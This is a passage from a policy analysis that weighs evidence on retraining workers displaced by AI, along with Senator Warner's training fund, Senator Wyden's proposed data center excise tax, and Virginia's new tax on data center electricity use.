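They call this evidence inconclusive because the groups ended up with similar amounts of training. Half of the people who could get vouchers enrolled in a course, but so did 41 percent of those who could get only staff help. If training raised a person's pay by $4,000 a year, that nine-point gap in enrollment would make the groups' average pay differ by only $360 a year, which a study could easily miss.

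Training cost about $3,200 per person in both groups, counting people who took none. The main difference was that taxpayers paid $1,521 of it where vouchers were available and $1,222 where they weren't. Many people would have found and paid for a course without a voucher, so the Fund would pay for some training that would have happened anyway.

Staff help did better. In payroll records, people who could get it earned about $3,300 (7 percent) more over three years than people limited to basic services. In the survey, the gain was $7,100 over 30 months. Both figures are surprisingly large, since people who could get staff help received an average of only 27 more minutes of individual help. Counselors may have steered them toward courses that led to a recognized credential, and that advice would take little time. The smaller estimate seems safer, and it would still justify the cost, because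 the additional counseling, workshops and similar services cost only about $114 per person.

The trial took place when unemployment was around 8 percent and training budgets were at their lowest in more than a decade. About 77 percent of participants had no education beyond high school. An accountant who lost her job to AI in 2027 would be in a different position, but it isn't clear that a voucher worth about $3,500 would help her more than it would help them.

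### Training designed with employers

Only 41 percent of people in the voucher group who trained for a particular occupation found a job in it. Mathematica took this as a sign that courses often didn't match what local employers needed, and cited better results from sectoral training.

WorkAdvance, one of the main trials of job training for specific industries, randomly assigned about 2,560 low-income job seekers in New York, Ohio and Oklahoma to either an offer of a place or a control group. Four organizations trained people for fields such as information technology and health care. In the second year, people offered a place earned about 14 percent more than the control group. The gain was largest at Per Scholas, a New York organization that trains people for technology jobs. WorkAdvance cost roughly $5,200 to $6,700 per person.

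Project QUEST, in San Antonio, helped people through community college courses, mostly in health care, with counseling and money for expenses. Its trial had only about 400 people, but six years after joining, those offered the program were earning about $5,000 a year more than those who were not. The program cost around $10,500 per person.

Year Up gives adults aged 18 to 24 six months of full-time training, then places them in company internships for another six months. In a trial of about 2,500 people, the program raised earnings by around $7,000 a year. It cost about $28,000 per person, but employers paid more than half of that in exchange for the interns' work.

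The economist Lawrence Katz and three coauthors reviewed trials of this kind and found pay gains of about 12 percent to more than 30 percent. The programs raised pay mostly by getting people into better-paid occupations and industries, less by getting more of them into work. They all prepared people for specific jobs that local employers were trying to fill, taught workplace habits as well as technical skills, and helped with problems that might make someone quit.

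The programs also screened applicants and turned many away. The trials compared only people who had passed the screening, so their results are valid for that group, but a job center open to everyone should expect smaller gains. The trials also can't show whether graduates took jobs that other applicants would have gotten. If a bank has ten entry-level openings and gives three to Year Up interns, three other young people may miss out on those jobs. This would be a bigger problem if AI reduced the number of openings, as the payroll evidence suggests it is doing in some occupations.

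Apprenticeships, in which people earn a wage while they learn, are another way of involving employers. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) found that apprenticeships had the highest success rate in the current federal system. Motivated people may be more likely to get apprenticeships, so some of that success may not be due to the program. Only about 2 percent of the training in 2023–24 involved an apprenticeship.

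### Retraining people from jobs exposed to AI

The most encouraging recent evidence on vouchers comes from *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), which compared people who received federally funded training between 2012 and 2024 with similar people who got only job-search help. Among those who had left occupations highly exposed to AI, training was associated with about $1,000 more in earnings per quarter before 2020 and $3,000 more by 2022–2024. The economists attribute the gains mostly to people moving into jobs that AI is less able to do.

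A gain of $1,000 a quarter, or $4,000 a year, is consistent with the randomized trial, which found no gain but could easily have missed an effect of that size. The later figure of $12,000 a year is harder to accept, because it would make a voucher worth a few thousand dollars one of the best investments the government could make.

The study's method makes its results uncertain. In an earlier version, Hyman and colleagues matched each trainee with someone who had left a similar occupation and finished the program in the same year. The two had similar earnings beforehand, but the trainee may have been more determined or made a better impression on the caseworker who approved the course. Local boards had complete occupation records for only 22 percent of trainees, and the main analysis included only people who were employed both before and after the program. It also followed them for only three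 quarters after they finished.

The earlier version linked the high returns to the tight job market in the last few years of the period, when employers had to consider people they might otherwise have rejected. Employers are hiring much less now, so the returns may have fallen too.

The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that the most common exposed jobs among these trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk. Warner talks most about a different group, office professionals. Paralegals and programmers have more education and usually more pay to lose, so a short course is less likely to get them back to their old salary.

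Jacobs and Canedy are much more pessimistic. They studied 23 million records from the federal system between 2017 and 2023 and found that 45 percent of participants with usable job records went back to their old industry and 27 percent to the same occupation. They conclude that the system gives people a second chance at steady work but rarely moves them out of jobs that machines could take over.

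That conclusion applies mainly to job search help, since only about 5 percent of participants received any training. Of those who did, 39 percent moved into work with fewer routine mental tasks, compared with 22 percent of other participants. About three-quarters of trainees also saw their pay rise, but before enrolling they had earned roughly half as much as other participants. Many had probably enrolled during an unusually bad spell and would have regained some of their earnings without training.

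The two studies also measure different risks. Jacobs and Canedy looked at how routine a job was, which is a good guide to its risk from older kinds of automation but a poor guide to its risk from AI. A cashier who became a junior programmer would count as a success on their index, even though AI can do much of a junior programmer's work.

### Whether the training would stay useful

A worker can lose months of pay retraining for a job that AI then takes over. If the course and time off cost her $12,000 and she then earns $4,000 more a year, she needs three years to break even, and AI models could improve a great deal in that time.

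*Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) argues that schools may choose the wrong subjects because AI is good at both teaching and doing work with clear rules and checkable answers, such as basic programming. A school that sees how quickly its students learn these skills with AI may teach more of them just as employers stop paying for them. The evidence is thin. Peterson asked 20 educators where AI would help teaching most and compared their answers with AI models' ranking of which skills AI would replace. The two lists overlapped moderately. But workforce boards could easily make a similar mistake, because they approve courses based on which jobs are in demand now.

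Experience may lose value too. The model in *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) divides what people learn on the job into knowledge that AI makes more useful and routines tied to older technology, which AI makes obsolete. Young workers are still learning quickly and have few old routines to lose, but for someone late in a career, the loss can be larger than the gain. This is a theory, and so far it is young workers who have fallen behind in jobs exposed to AI. But it suggests that a displaced 55-year-old might lose more than a short course could replace.

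Training for work that AI can't easily do seems safest, and the first version of Hyman and colleagues' study supports this. Workers from AI-exposed jobs who aimed for another highly exposed occupation gained about 29 percent less from training than AI-exposed workers in general. This is a reason for caution about some office jobs, but it is little evidence for or against Warner's idea of teaching people to use AI, because the measure of exposure covers any occupation whose tasks suit AI, whether or not the course taught AI skills.

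Nursing, which Warner often mentions, looks fairly safe for now because it involves physical care. Truck driving, the most common occupation after federal training in Jacobs and Canedy's data at 16 percent, is riskier because self-driving trucks could eventually replace many drivers. Short courses leave less time for the job to change before the student finishes, and they cost less to repeat. The Fund Act's tuition grants could pay for four-year degrees, which carry the most risk that the job will change before graduation.

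### How many people $6 billion could train

The Fund might receive about $6 billion a year. If Congress released all of it and the Labor Department spent it only on training, how many people it could help would depend on the kind of training.

| Training | Cost per person | People per year |
|---|---|---|
| Current federal vouchers | $2,500 | 2.4 million |
| Vouchers in the randomized trial | $3,490 | 1.7 million |
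| WorkAdvance | about $6,000 | 1 million |
| Project QUEST | about $10,500 | 570,000 |
| Year Up | about $28,000 | 210,000 |

The cost of current vouchers is based on Jacobs and Canedy's report that the government spends $500 million a year on about 200,000 of them. Most of the other costs are more than ten years old. Adjusting them for inflation would reduce the number of people by roughly a third.

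Nobody knows how many people AI will displace, but *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* estimates how many are at risk. In one version of the study, 37.1 million people are in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, and 26.5 million of them are in occupations where workers are relatively well placed to change jobs. That version puts 6.1 million people in the group that is highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt, while another puts 3.3 million there.

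If a tenth of the 37.1 million lost their jobs over the Fund's five years, or about 740,000 people a year, the Fund would have around $8,100 for each of them. That is more than WorkAdvance cost per person but less than Project QUEST did. If a fifth lost their jobs, the Fund would have about $4,000 each, little more than the price of a voucher.

In the randomized trial, only half of the people who could get vouchers took any course, so the Fund might need to train 370,000 people a year in the milder case. Many of them would also need something to live on. Paying each person $400 a week for six months would cost $10,400, and a $6,000 course would bring the total to $16,400. At that price, $6 billion would cover about 366,000 people, nearly the number who might enroll. That would leave nothing for people who lost their jobs for other reasons, who could also apply under the Fund Act.

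Finding enough good courses could be as hard as paying for them. The main federal programs for adults and displaced workers received about $2 billion in the year to June 2016, according to Mathematica, so the Fund could be several times as large as the system it would use. Vouchers are the quickest way to spend that much because job centers and approved courses already exist, while a program like Year Up has to find employers willing to take interns before it can grow.

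### Which parts of the Fund Act the evidence favors

The bill's industry partnerships have the best evidence, but only if employers take part, which the bill doesn't require. Requiring several employers to help design each course and interview its graduates would make the partnerships much more like the programs that worked. The sectoral trials also support the bill's help with child care and transportation, since they combined training with this kind of support. In the voucher trial, about one in five trainees with access to vouchers left a course before finishing, some because of money or practical problems.

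The case for individual training accounts is weaker. Hyman and colleagues' results support keeping them, especially for workers moving into jobs less exposed to AI, but not spending most of the Fund on them. Jacobs and Canedy point out that job seekers can choose from more than 75,000 programs but lack comparable information on how graduates do. Counselors could help them choose. Staff help was the most cost-effective service in the randomized trial, but none of the Fund's main uses is devoted to it.

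Wage insurance probably deserves more than the small pilots the bill allows. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 and over who took a lower-paid job. It covered half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years, and the program appeared to pay for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on unemployment benefits.

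Wage insurance may not work as well for a 30-year-old, who might do better by holding out for a job with more chance of promotion. It also can't help graduates who have never had a job, because they have no earlier wage to insure. A program like Year Up is a closer fit for them, although its trial enrolled low-income young adults, most of whom had no college degree.

The bill would fund better job data, which could help settle some of these questions. Hyman and colleagues had to leave out most trainees because local boards had not recorded their occupations. With job titles in state wage records, researchers could see what work people found after training and whether they still had it several years later.

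## Wyden's excise tax and the prospects in Congress

Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate's tax-writing Finance Committee, wants data centers to pay an annual tax on their sales. His staff published the idea on August 6, 2026, about two weeks after Warner introduced his bills, and Wyden released draft legislation on October 23. Like Warner, he would take bonus depreciation away from data centers. But Warner's change would mostly make companies pay tax sooner, while Wyden's new tax would keep raising money as long as data centers had customers. Wyden also wrote a companion bill to improve unemployment benefits.

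Republicans lost the House and the Senate in November, so Wyden is in line to chair the Finance Committee in January 2027. That probably gives his plan a better chance of a committee vote than Warner's, although President Trump could veto either one.

### How the tax would work

An excise tax applies to one product or activity. Wyden's would apply to a data center's gross receipts, which are its sales before subtracting costs. The design comes from a white paper by the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff, *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), which put the rate at a "low single-digit" percentage.

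The data center's operator, the business that runs it and can sell its services, would owe the tax. The operator is usually the owner, but if a property company leased a building to a cloud company that ran the center, the cloud company would pay.

A data center could owe the tax without running any AI, because the definition covers places that mainly hold equipment for processing, storing and transmitting digital information. The Treasury wouldn't have to apply anything like Warner's 20 percent test, but businesses that have nothing to do with AI could pay too.

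The staff planned to exempt internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments that serve a firm's own workers, and small local operators that don't sell to hyperscalers (the largest cloud and AI companies). As Lautz and colleagues point out, the white paper doesn't define "internet infrastructure" or "small local data center operators." Wyden would still have to decide where the exemptions end.

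Most operators, but not the largest companies, would also get a discount for equipment and buildings they were using before 2024, when the current boom was beginning. In the staff's example, a center with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20 percent less tax. The discount would shrink as the operator replaced its old servers.

A hyperscaler would start paying Wyden's tax on all its U.S. centers at once, whereas under Warner's proposal existing centers would owe nothing extra until they bought new equipment. Wyden's tax would also grow as customers bought more computing, so it would follow the spread of AI more closely than a tax on equipment purchases would.

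### Sales that stay inside a company

A tax on sales works poorly when a company is its own customer. A hyperscaler that uses its data center to run its own chatbot sells the chatbot to the public but never sells the computing. It could also sell computing cheaply to a company it partly owns, which would make the data center's receipts look small.

The staff proposes estimating what the center should have earned. The estimate would add part of the cost of the building and equipment to yearly expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, then add a profit margin typical of the technology industry. The operator would pay tax on this estimate or its actual receipts, whichever was greater.

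Suppose a data center cost $10 billion and the rules counted a fifth of that, $2 billion, each year. With $500 million in yearly expenses and a 20 percent markup, the estimated receipts would be $3 billion. If the company sold $1 billion of computing to outsiders and used the rest itself, a 3 percent tax on actual sales would raise $30 million, but the minimum would raise the tax to $90 million. The staff didn't specify the share of the cost or the markup, so these figures only illustrate the method.

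The white paper suggests applying the minimum to every data center owned, leased or operated by a business with more than $25 billion of data center assets, and to any center that mostly serves a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data center services. A company couldn't escape the minimum by letting someone else own the building while it guaranteed the loans, because the staff would treat that arrangement as control.

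Some rule like this is necessary because the tax would otherwise miss much of the computing that the largest AI companies do for themselves. But the rule would sometimes tax companies on sales they never made. For example, a company whose new data center was half empty would still owe tax on its costs plus a markup. The staff considered a limited credit for companies that pay the minimum one year and tax on their actual receipts the next, which might reduce this problem.

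Lautz and colleagues worry that the language about "complex financial arrangements" could cover businesses that don't control a data center in any ordinary sense. The concern seems fair, because so many lenders, landlords and chip suppliers have money in these projects.

### How a small rate can take a large share of profit

The main objection is that a company pays tax on its sales even if it makes little or no profit. If a data center has $100 million in sales and $90 million in costs, a 4 percent tax on its sales would be $4 million, or 40 percent of its $10 million profit. If its costs were $98 million, the same tax would be twice its $2 million profit, and it would lose money. Lautz and colleagues use these two cases to argue that "low single digits" can be misleading.

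| Profit margin before the tax | Share of profit taken at 3 percent | Share of profit taken at 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 150 percent | 200 percent |
| 10 percent | 30 percent | 40 percent |
| 15 percent | 20 percent | 27 percent |
| 30 percent | 10 percent | 13 percent |

These shares come on top of the corporate income tax. At a 10 percent margin, the company in the example would have $6 million left after a 4 percent tax and would owe 21 percent of that. It would keep $4.7 million of its $10 million, compared with $7.9 million today.

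Michel (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, worked through a more realistic case in *Senator Wyden's AI Tax Could Push Data Center Tax Rates Above 100*. He applied a 3 percent revenue tax to a model $1 billion data center with $220 million in revenue and a 15 percent margin. The center would owe another $6.6 million a year, a fifth of its profit. In Charlotte, North Carolina, its total taxes would rise from 24 percent of profit to 44 percent. In Santa Clara County, California, where property and electricity taxes are much higher, they would rise from 80 percent to 100 percent.

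The Santa Clara figure is somewhat too high because businesses can usually deduct excise taxes from their taxable income. Deducting the $6.6 million would reduce the center's federal income tax by about $1.4 million. That would bring the total to roughly 96 percent of the profit, which would still leave investors very little. The deduction would not be available if Congress made the new tax nondeductible, as it did with its tax on stock buybacks.

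A bigger problem is that both calculations leave out price increases. Michel's data center could cover the whole tax by charging about 3 percent more. Many operators could probably do that when customers are competing for computing power, and AI developers and their users would then bear much of the cost. An operator locked into a long fixed-price contract couldn't pass on the tax this way.

The 200 percent case also assumes an unusually low margin for a data center. Michel gives 1 to 3 percent as the typical margin for grocery stores. But he is right that the less profitable an operator is, the larger the share of its profit the tax would take. Wyden wants the tax to fall mainly on hyperscalers, but if they have the highest margins, it would take the smallest share of their profits. Wyden's exemption for small local operators would protect some of the hyperscalers' competitors, but not a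 mid-sized company that rents computing to a hyperscaler.

Wyden's plan would be harder on new companies than Warner's bill. A start-up would owe Wyden's tax from its first sale, perhaps years before it made a profit, whereas Warner's bill would have little immediate effect on a company that was still losing money.

### Why tax sales anyway

The strongest argument for taxing sales is that companies can reduce their reported profits more easily than their reported sales. A company can lower its taxable profit with depreciation, interest and research deductions, or by moving income to a subsidiary in a low-tax country. Large AI companies can therefore pay little income tax during a building boom even when their sales are growing quickly. They would still owe Wyden's tax in those years, when workers may already be losing jobs.

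The excise tax would also raise money more steadily than Warner's change, because the government wouldn't have to give any of it back later. At 3 percent, the tax would need about $200 billion a year in taxable receipts to match the $5.9 billion a year that Warner's Fund might get. It could keep raising that amount after five years.

The cost to companies would be higher for the same reason. Even if all of Michel's $1 billion center were equipment, losing bonus depreciation would have a lasting cost to its owner of about $26 million, roughly the same as four years of the excise tax. Wyden would both end bonus depreciation and impose the excise tax.

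The staff argue that this wouldn't stop construction, because hyperscalers are spending roughly $700 billion on data centers in 2026 and need no encouragement. Michel thinks the tax could end new development. That seems unlikely for profitable companies that can raise prices, but low-margin projects in high-tax counties could well become unprofitable.

A yearly tax also gives companies more reason to build abroad than Warner's one-time cost does. The white paper left open how to treat foreign centers that serve American customers, but suggested that other barriers might keep companies from using them to avoid the tax. It did specify that data centers in space would pay tax on any services they sold in the United States. The rules for centers in Canada should be settled at least as early as those for orbit, because a company could build in Canada much sooner.

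### What changed in October

In August, Wyden's staff were still asking for suggestions on how to use the revenue from the excise tax, though Wyden wanted to give priority to people harmed by AI. By October 23, he was describing the tax as a way to fund worker assistance, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026).

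The white paper also proposed withdrawing three tax benefits from new data centers: bonus depreciation, opportunity zones and favorable treatment of real estate investment trusts. Opportunity zones give investors a tax break for putting money into low-income areas, and the staff argued that data centers create too few lasting jobs there to justify the break. Real estate investment trusts are companies that own property and generally avoid corporate tax on the income they pay to shareholders.

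The October announcement also lists research and development tax credits. Unlike bonus depreciation, which postpones tax, a credit reduces the total a company owes, so withdrawing one raises revenue that the government doesn't lose in later years. The announcement doesn't mention real estate investment trusts, but it presents its list as examples.

Wyden's staff wanted all these changes in addition to higher corporate taxes, including a higher income tax rate. The corporate tax increases would address the concerns of some economists who think Congress should tax capital in general before singling out AI, but would also make the package harder to pass.

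### Income for people who lose their jobs

The companion bill, the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, would set new minimum standards for unemployment benefits, which now vary by state. Benefits would last longer in a downturn, and more types of workers would qualify. People who still didn't qualify, including gig workers, could get a jobseeker's allowance.

A separate program called Transition Wages would support people who lose jobs to AI while they study or retrain for better-paid work. Warner's bill, by contrast, doesn't guarantee people an income while they train. Transition Wages resembles the combination of long training and income support that seems to have worked in Trade Adjustment Assistance.

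If Wyden's Transition Wages were open only to people displaced by AI, someone would have to decide which workers had lost their jobs to AI, a problem Warner's bill avoids. Congress could avoid this by offering the program to everyone in certain occupations or to all displaced workers, but the second option could cost far more.

The jobseeker's allowance may be the more useful part for young people. If it didn't require a work history, it would reach graduates who had never found a job, and nobody would have to prove why employers hadn't hired them.

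More generous benefits can also lead people to search longer before accepting a job. That is a drawback if they would have found equally good work sooner, but it can be worthwhile if it keeps a laid-off programmer from taking the first warehouse job available.

The two bills are separate, so Congress could raise the tax without improving benefits or improve benefits with borrowed money. Warner's Fund ties the tax to the programs more firmly, but Congress would still have to approve its spending. People who qualify for unemployment benefits generally get them without such a vote.

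### Where the bills stand

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then will lapse. Its sponsor would have to introduce it again, with a new number, and start over in committee. Warner won another term, so he can do that himself.

| Proposal | Lead sponsor | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund Act (S.5055) and Disclosure Act (S.5054) | Warner | Introduced July 21 |
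| Data center excise tax | Wyden | Draft released October 23 |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Wyden | Draft released October 23, with three cosponsors |
| Tax on AI use (H.R.10044) | Rep. Greg Casar, D-Texas | Introduced August 6 |
| Tax on data centers' electricity (H.R.10102) | Rep. Andrea Salinas, D-Oregon | Introduced in August |
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (S.4825) | Sanders | Introduced in June |
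| Data center moratorium (S.4214) | Sanders | In the Senate Commerce Committee |

Leddy lists most of these tax bills together, and a few more have appeared since. In September, Representatives Kristen McDonald Rivet, Don Davis and Chris Pappas introduced the Reverse Big Ugly Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act, according to *Pappas Helps Introduce New Legislation to Stop Tax Giveaways for Data Centers* (Congressman Chris Pappas, 2026).

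Congress has almost no time left to pass any of them. Members returned on November 30 with less than three weeks scheduled and a December 11 deadline to avoid a government shutdown, according to Political Wire's *Congress Strains to Finish Lame-Duck Business* (2026). It lists the defense bill, the farm bill and a ban on stock trading by members of Congress among the unfinished priorities, but no tax on data centers or AI. A year-end tax package is possible, but the changes that Law360's *Tax Policy To Watch After The Midterm Elections* describes as ripe for inclusion are about how the IRS is run.

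Wyden's worker bill has the most important backers of the group. Its cosponsors are Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer, Michael Bennet of Colorado and Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts. The announcement names no cosponsors for the excise tax, which suggests Democratic leaders were more comfortable promising benefits than choosing a tax to pay for them.

Democrats have many tax proposals to choose from. NOTUS's *Democrats' Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* counted roughly half a dozen competing Democratic approaches to AI in August, and several likely presidential candidates have their own plans. Warner's bill is one of the mildest, which could attract moderates but gives him little to offer colleagues who want the industry to pay much more.

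### What Republicans have supported

Both parties have been willing to make data centers pay for the power they use. On November 9, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to begin debating a bill to speed up approval of energy and infrastructure projects. One provision would require AI companies and data center developers to pay for the electricity and grid upgrades they need (Greenwood, 2026, *Senators who voted against data centers paying own energy bills*).

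Opponents included Virginia's other senator, Tim Kaine, and Chris Van Hollen, who leads the Power for the People Act and plainly has no objection to charging data centers for power. The bill they opposed covers much more than data centers, so a vote against it is weak evidence of how a senator views them.

Senate Democrats had already blocked a narrower House bill that Republicans presented as protection for electricity customers. The Democrats said it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. During the November debate, Senate Republicans blocked a vote on Wyden's amendment to ban data centers on public land (Common Dreams' *Wyden Denounces Senate GOP for Blocking Effort to Ban Data Centers* (2026)).

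Few Republicans seem ready to go from charging data centers for electricity to funding job training. Bernie Moreno of Ohio comes closest. He proposed a federal tax equal to the full value of any tax incentive that a state or local government gives a data center, according to *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide* (Bramwell, 2026). But if the tax worked, states would stop offering the incentives, and there would be no revenue to fund a worker program.

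Other Republicans warn that slowing construction would help China, the same argument Warner made against a moratorium. Trump signed the law that made full bonus depreciation permanent, and both Warner and Wyden are asking him to reverse part of it.

### What could pass in 2027

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but it has to deal with taxes and spending. Some Republicans hoped to pass one more such bill before they lost power, but by mid-November that looked unlikely, according to *GOP Hopes Fade for Major Lame-Duck Agenda* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Democrats will be able to try to use reconciliation from January.

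Wyden's excise tax would fit a reconciliation bill well, because its main effect is to raise money. Warner's tax change would fit too, but a five-year version would raise little overall over the ten years such bills usually cover. The training programs would then need other funding or would add to the deficit.

Senate rules also exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is incidental. The Disclosure Act's energy and water reports would probably have to come out, and Warner would need to rewrite the Fund so that its spending didn't depend on later appropriations. Federal money for unemployment benefits should qualify, but new standards that force states to change their programs might not.

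Even then, Democrats would need nearly complete agreement. EY (2026) quotes one assessment that leaders need 50 votes to take up a bill, 50 to defeat each hostile amendment and 50 to pass it. Democrats would need 51, since a Republican vice president breaks ties until 2029. They would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

A tax on data centers therefore has little chance before 2029 unless Republicans want something in return. Colgren (2026), in *2026 Midterm Elections Shift Control of Congress, Reshaping Tax Policy Outlook*, expects divided government to favor targeted bipartisan tax measures over sweeping ones. Warner's temporary change is a more plausible part of such a deal than a permanent tax on sales. His bills for a commission and better job data are even more likely, because they already have Republican cosponsors and wouldn't raise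 anyone's taxes.

### Industry, unions and voters

The real estate industry objects even to the parts of Wyden's plan that only remove tax breaks. Roundtable Weekly calls them "discriminatory tax penalties" because other businesses could still claim the same breaks. The description is reasonable for the loss of bonus depreciation, which nearly every industry can claim. It is less convincing for opportunity zones, which exist to help poor areas and which Congress could sensibly limit to projects that do so.

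The consumer group Public Citizen supports the excise tax and suggests adding one on energy use (*Response to Senator Wyden's Data Center Public Investment excise tax proposal* (2026)). The National Employment Law Project, the Economic Security Project and Employ America have endorsed the worker bill, but none of them is a union. Wyden will probably need support from unions like those that endorsed Mark Kelly's plan to make his drafts a party priority.

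Democrats see a political opportunity in the polls. NOTUS reports that 7 in 10 Americans told Gallup in May that they opposed building data centers near them, and that the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 percent to 39 percent in a year. Neither question was about a tax. People who oppose a data center because of noise or rising electricity bills may still oppose it if a tax pays for retraining workers. Mitch Jones of Food & Water Action, an environmental group, told NOTUS that new taxes alone would be "completely inadequate" to address the concerns behind most of the opposition.

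## Virginia's tax on the electricity data centers use

On July 1, 2026, three weeks before Warner introduced his bills, his home state of Virginia began taxing the electricity that data centers use. The tax is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the state expects it to raise $600 million a year for two years. State senators had wanted to end a much larger tax break on data center equipment and accepted the electricity tax as a compromise. The money goes into the state's general budget, and the law reserves none of it for people who lose their jobs.

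### The sales tax exemption

Virginia has let data center companies buy equipment without paying sales tax since 2010, and the exemption runs until 2035, according to WYDaily (2025). It covers servers, routers, some software, cooling equipment and backup generators, but not the building. Companies can use the exemption again when they replace equipment. To qualify, a company has to promise the state's economic development agency a minimum amount of investment and hiring.

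Officials once put the exemption's value at $80 million to $100 million a year. In the year to June 2024 it was worth over $1 billion, according to the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), which evaluates programs for the state legislature. Diaz and Levy (2026) reported in March, in *Virginia's starting to question whether its giant tax breaks for data centers*, that the projected cost had reached $1.6 billion a year. Companies reported saving $1.94 billion on $33.2 billion of purchases in the year to June 2025, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). The $1.94 billion includes lost local revenue, and the state didn't check the companies' numbers.

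### Does the exemption pay for itself?

In November, JLARC's staff estimated that the business the exemption attracted produced 22 cents in state taxes for every dollar companies saved, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). An earlier JLARC estimate was 48 cents, Cardinal News (2026) reported in June. The new estimate leaves out the property taxes that data centers pay to cities and counties.

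Those local taxes are larger than the state ones. The Department of Taxation's report estimates that data center investments made in the two years to June 2025 will produce $1.7 billion in state taxes and $3.6 billion in local taxes over five years. The exemption on those investments was worth $3.2 billion, which leaves state and local governments $2.1 billion ahead. Local governments collect most of the new revenue, but the state gives up most of the sales tax.

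The $2.1 billion also includes taxes from data centers that companies would have built in Virginia anyway. In 2019, JLARC estimated that 90 percent of the investment depended on the exemption. *Data Center Tax Exemption Summary Revised* (2025), from the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts, attributes only 30 percent of Georgia's data centers to that state's tax break. The table applies different shares to Virginia's figures.

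| Share of investment that depends on the exemption | State and local taxes with the exemption | State and local taxes without it | Gain or loss from the exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | $2.1 billion | $0.9 billion | +$1.3 billion |
| 75 percent | $2.1 billion | $2.1 billion | about 0 |
| 30 percent | $2.1 billion | $6.0 billion | −$3.9 billion |

The exemption therefore pays for itself only if about three-quarters of the investment would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Georgia's figure may not apply to Virginia, but 90 percent looks high for a state where the industry already has many buildings, cables and workers. The estimate also predates the AI boom, which has made it harder for companies to find enough power anywhere.

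### The budget deadlock

In early 2026, the Virginia Senate voted to end the exemption, with 21 Democrats and seven Republicans in favor. Its budget would have ended the exemption on January 1, 2027, according to the Virginia Association of Counties. Companies would then have paid sales tax of at least 5.3 percent.

Louise Lucas, the Democrat who chairs the Senate's finance committee, wanted the money for teachers' raises, health insurance, child care and other uses. The Data Center Coalition warned that the change would "effectively halt investment." Richard Stuart, a Republican senator, disagreed, saying, "This ain't going to slow this train down one iota." The electrical workers' union, many of whose members work on data center construction sites, lobbied to protect the industry.

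House Democrats wanted to keep the exemption. Governor Abigail Spanberger, also a Democrat, was wary of breaking the state's commitments to companies that had already invested. Her concern was reasonable, because companies had signed agreements with the state and could have expected the exemption to last until 2035. But the state made those commitments when it expected the exemption to cost far less.

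Lawmakers returned for a special budget session on April 23 and left within hours without a deal, according to Whiteford's *Virginia Data Center Tax Reform* (2026). In June, as a possible government shutdown approached, Lucas publicly told Spanberger to "read the damn room," according to the Washington Examiner's *Inside the fight over Virginia's data centers*. On June 22, both chambers passed a compromise that kept the exemption and added the electricity tax, according to Andrews's *Senate, House pass $600M/year electricity consumption tax* (2026). Spanberger signed it at the end of the month.

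### Who pays the electricity tax

The tax covers buildings that mainly store, manage and process digital data and have equipment to handle at least one megawatt of power. It exempts buildings that mainly provide internet access or other communication services. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) applies whether or not a data center runs AI.

Whoever pays the data center's electricity bill owes the tax, which appears as a separate line on the bill. Companies that generate their own power, for example with gas turbines or solar panels, owe it too. The State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities, collects the tax every month. Collection began in September, and the tax ends on June 30, 2028.

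The state can keep no more than $600 million a year from the tax. If the tax raises more, the commission subtracts its administrative costs and refunds the rest the following year, in proportion to what each operator paid. According to *Virginia's power tax exposes policy trade-offs* (Donnellan, 2026), data centers would have to use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year to reach the limit. The budget assumes that they will use at least that much, but collections could fall short.

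### The bill for a 100-megawatt data center

A 100-megawatt data center that runs at 90 percent of capacity on average uses 90,000 kilowatts. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, that comes to 788.4 million kilowatt-hours. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, the tax is about $8.7 million a year.

The refund could reduce this bill. If Virginia's data centers used 80 billion kilowatt-hours, the tax would raise $880 million and the state would return up to $280 million. The 100-megawatt center would get back about $2.8 million, leaving a final bill of $5.9 million. Because of the limit, Virginia's revenue stops growing once the industry's electricity use passes 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours, even if AI keeps spreading.

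The tax is small compared with the exemption. A company that buys $1 billion of servers saves at least $53 million in sales tax, enough to cover the electricity tax on the 100-megawatt center for about six years. For the whole industry, Donnellan notes that $600 million is less than a third of the $1.94 billion that companies reported saving in one year, although the $1.94 billion includes local taxes and varies with how much equipment they buy.

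### Where the money goes

The $600 million a year goes to Virginia's general fund, which pays for most ordinary state services. The tax law doesn't set aside any of it for displaced workers, improvements to the electric grid or the counties that host data centers. Lawmakers could spend some of it on job training, or spend it on roads or teachers' pay instead.

This differs greatly from Warner's plan, which would require his Fund to spend its money on workers, though Congress would decide when. Virginia's tax shows that lawmakers can agree to tax data centers without agreeing to spend the money on people affected by AI. The senators who pushed for the tax already had other uses for the money.

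### What host communities receive

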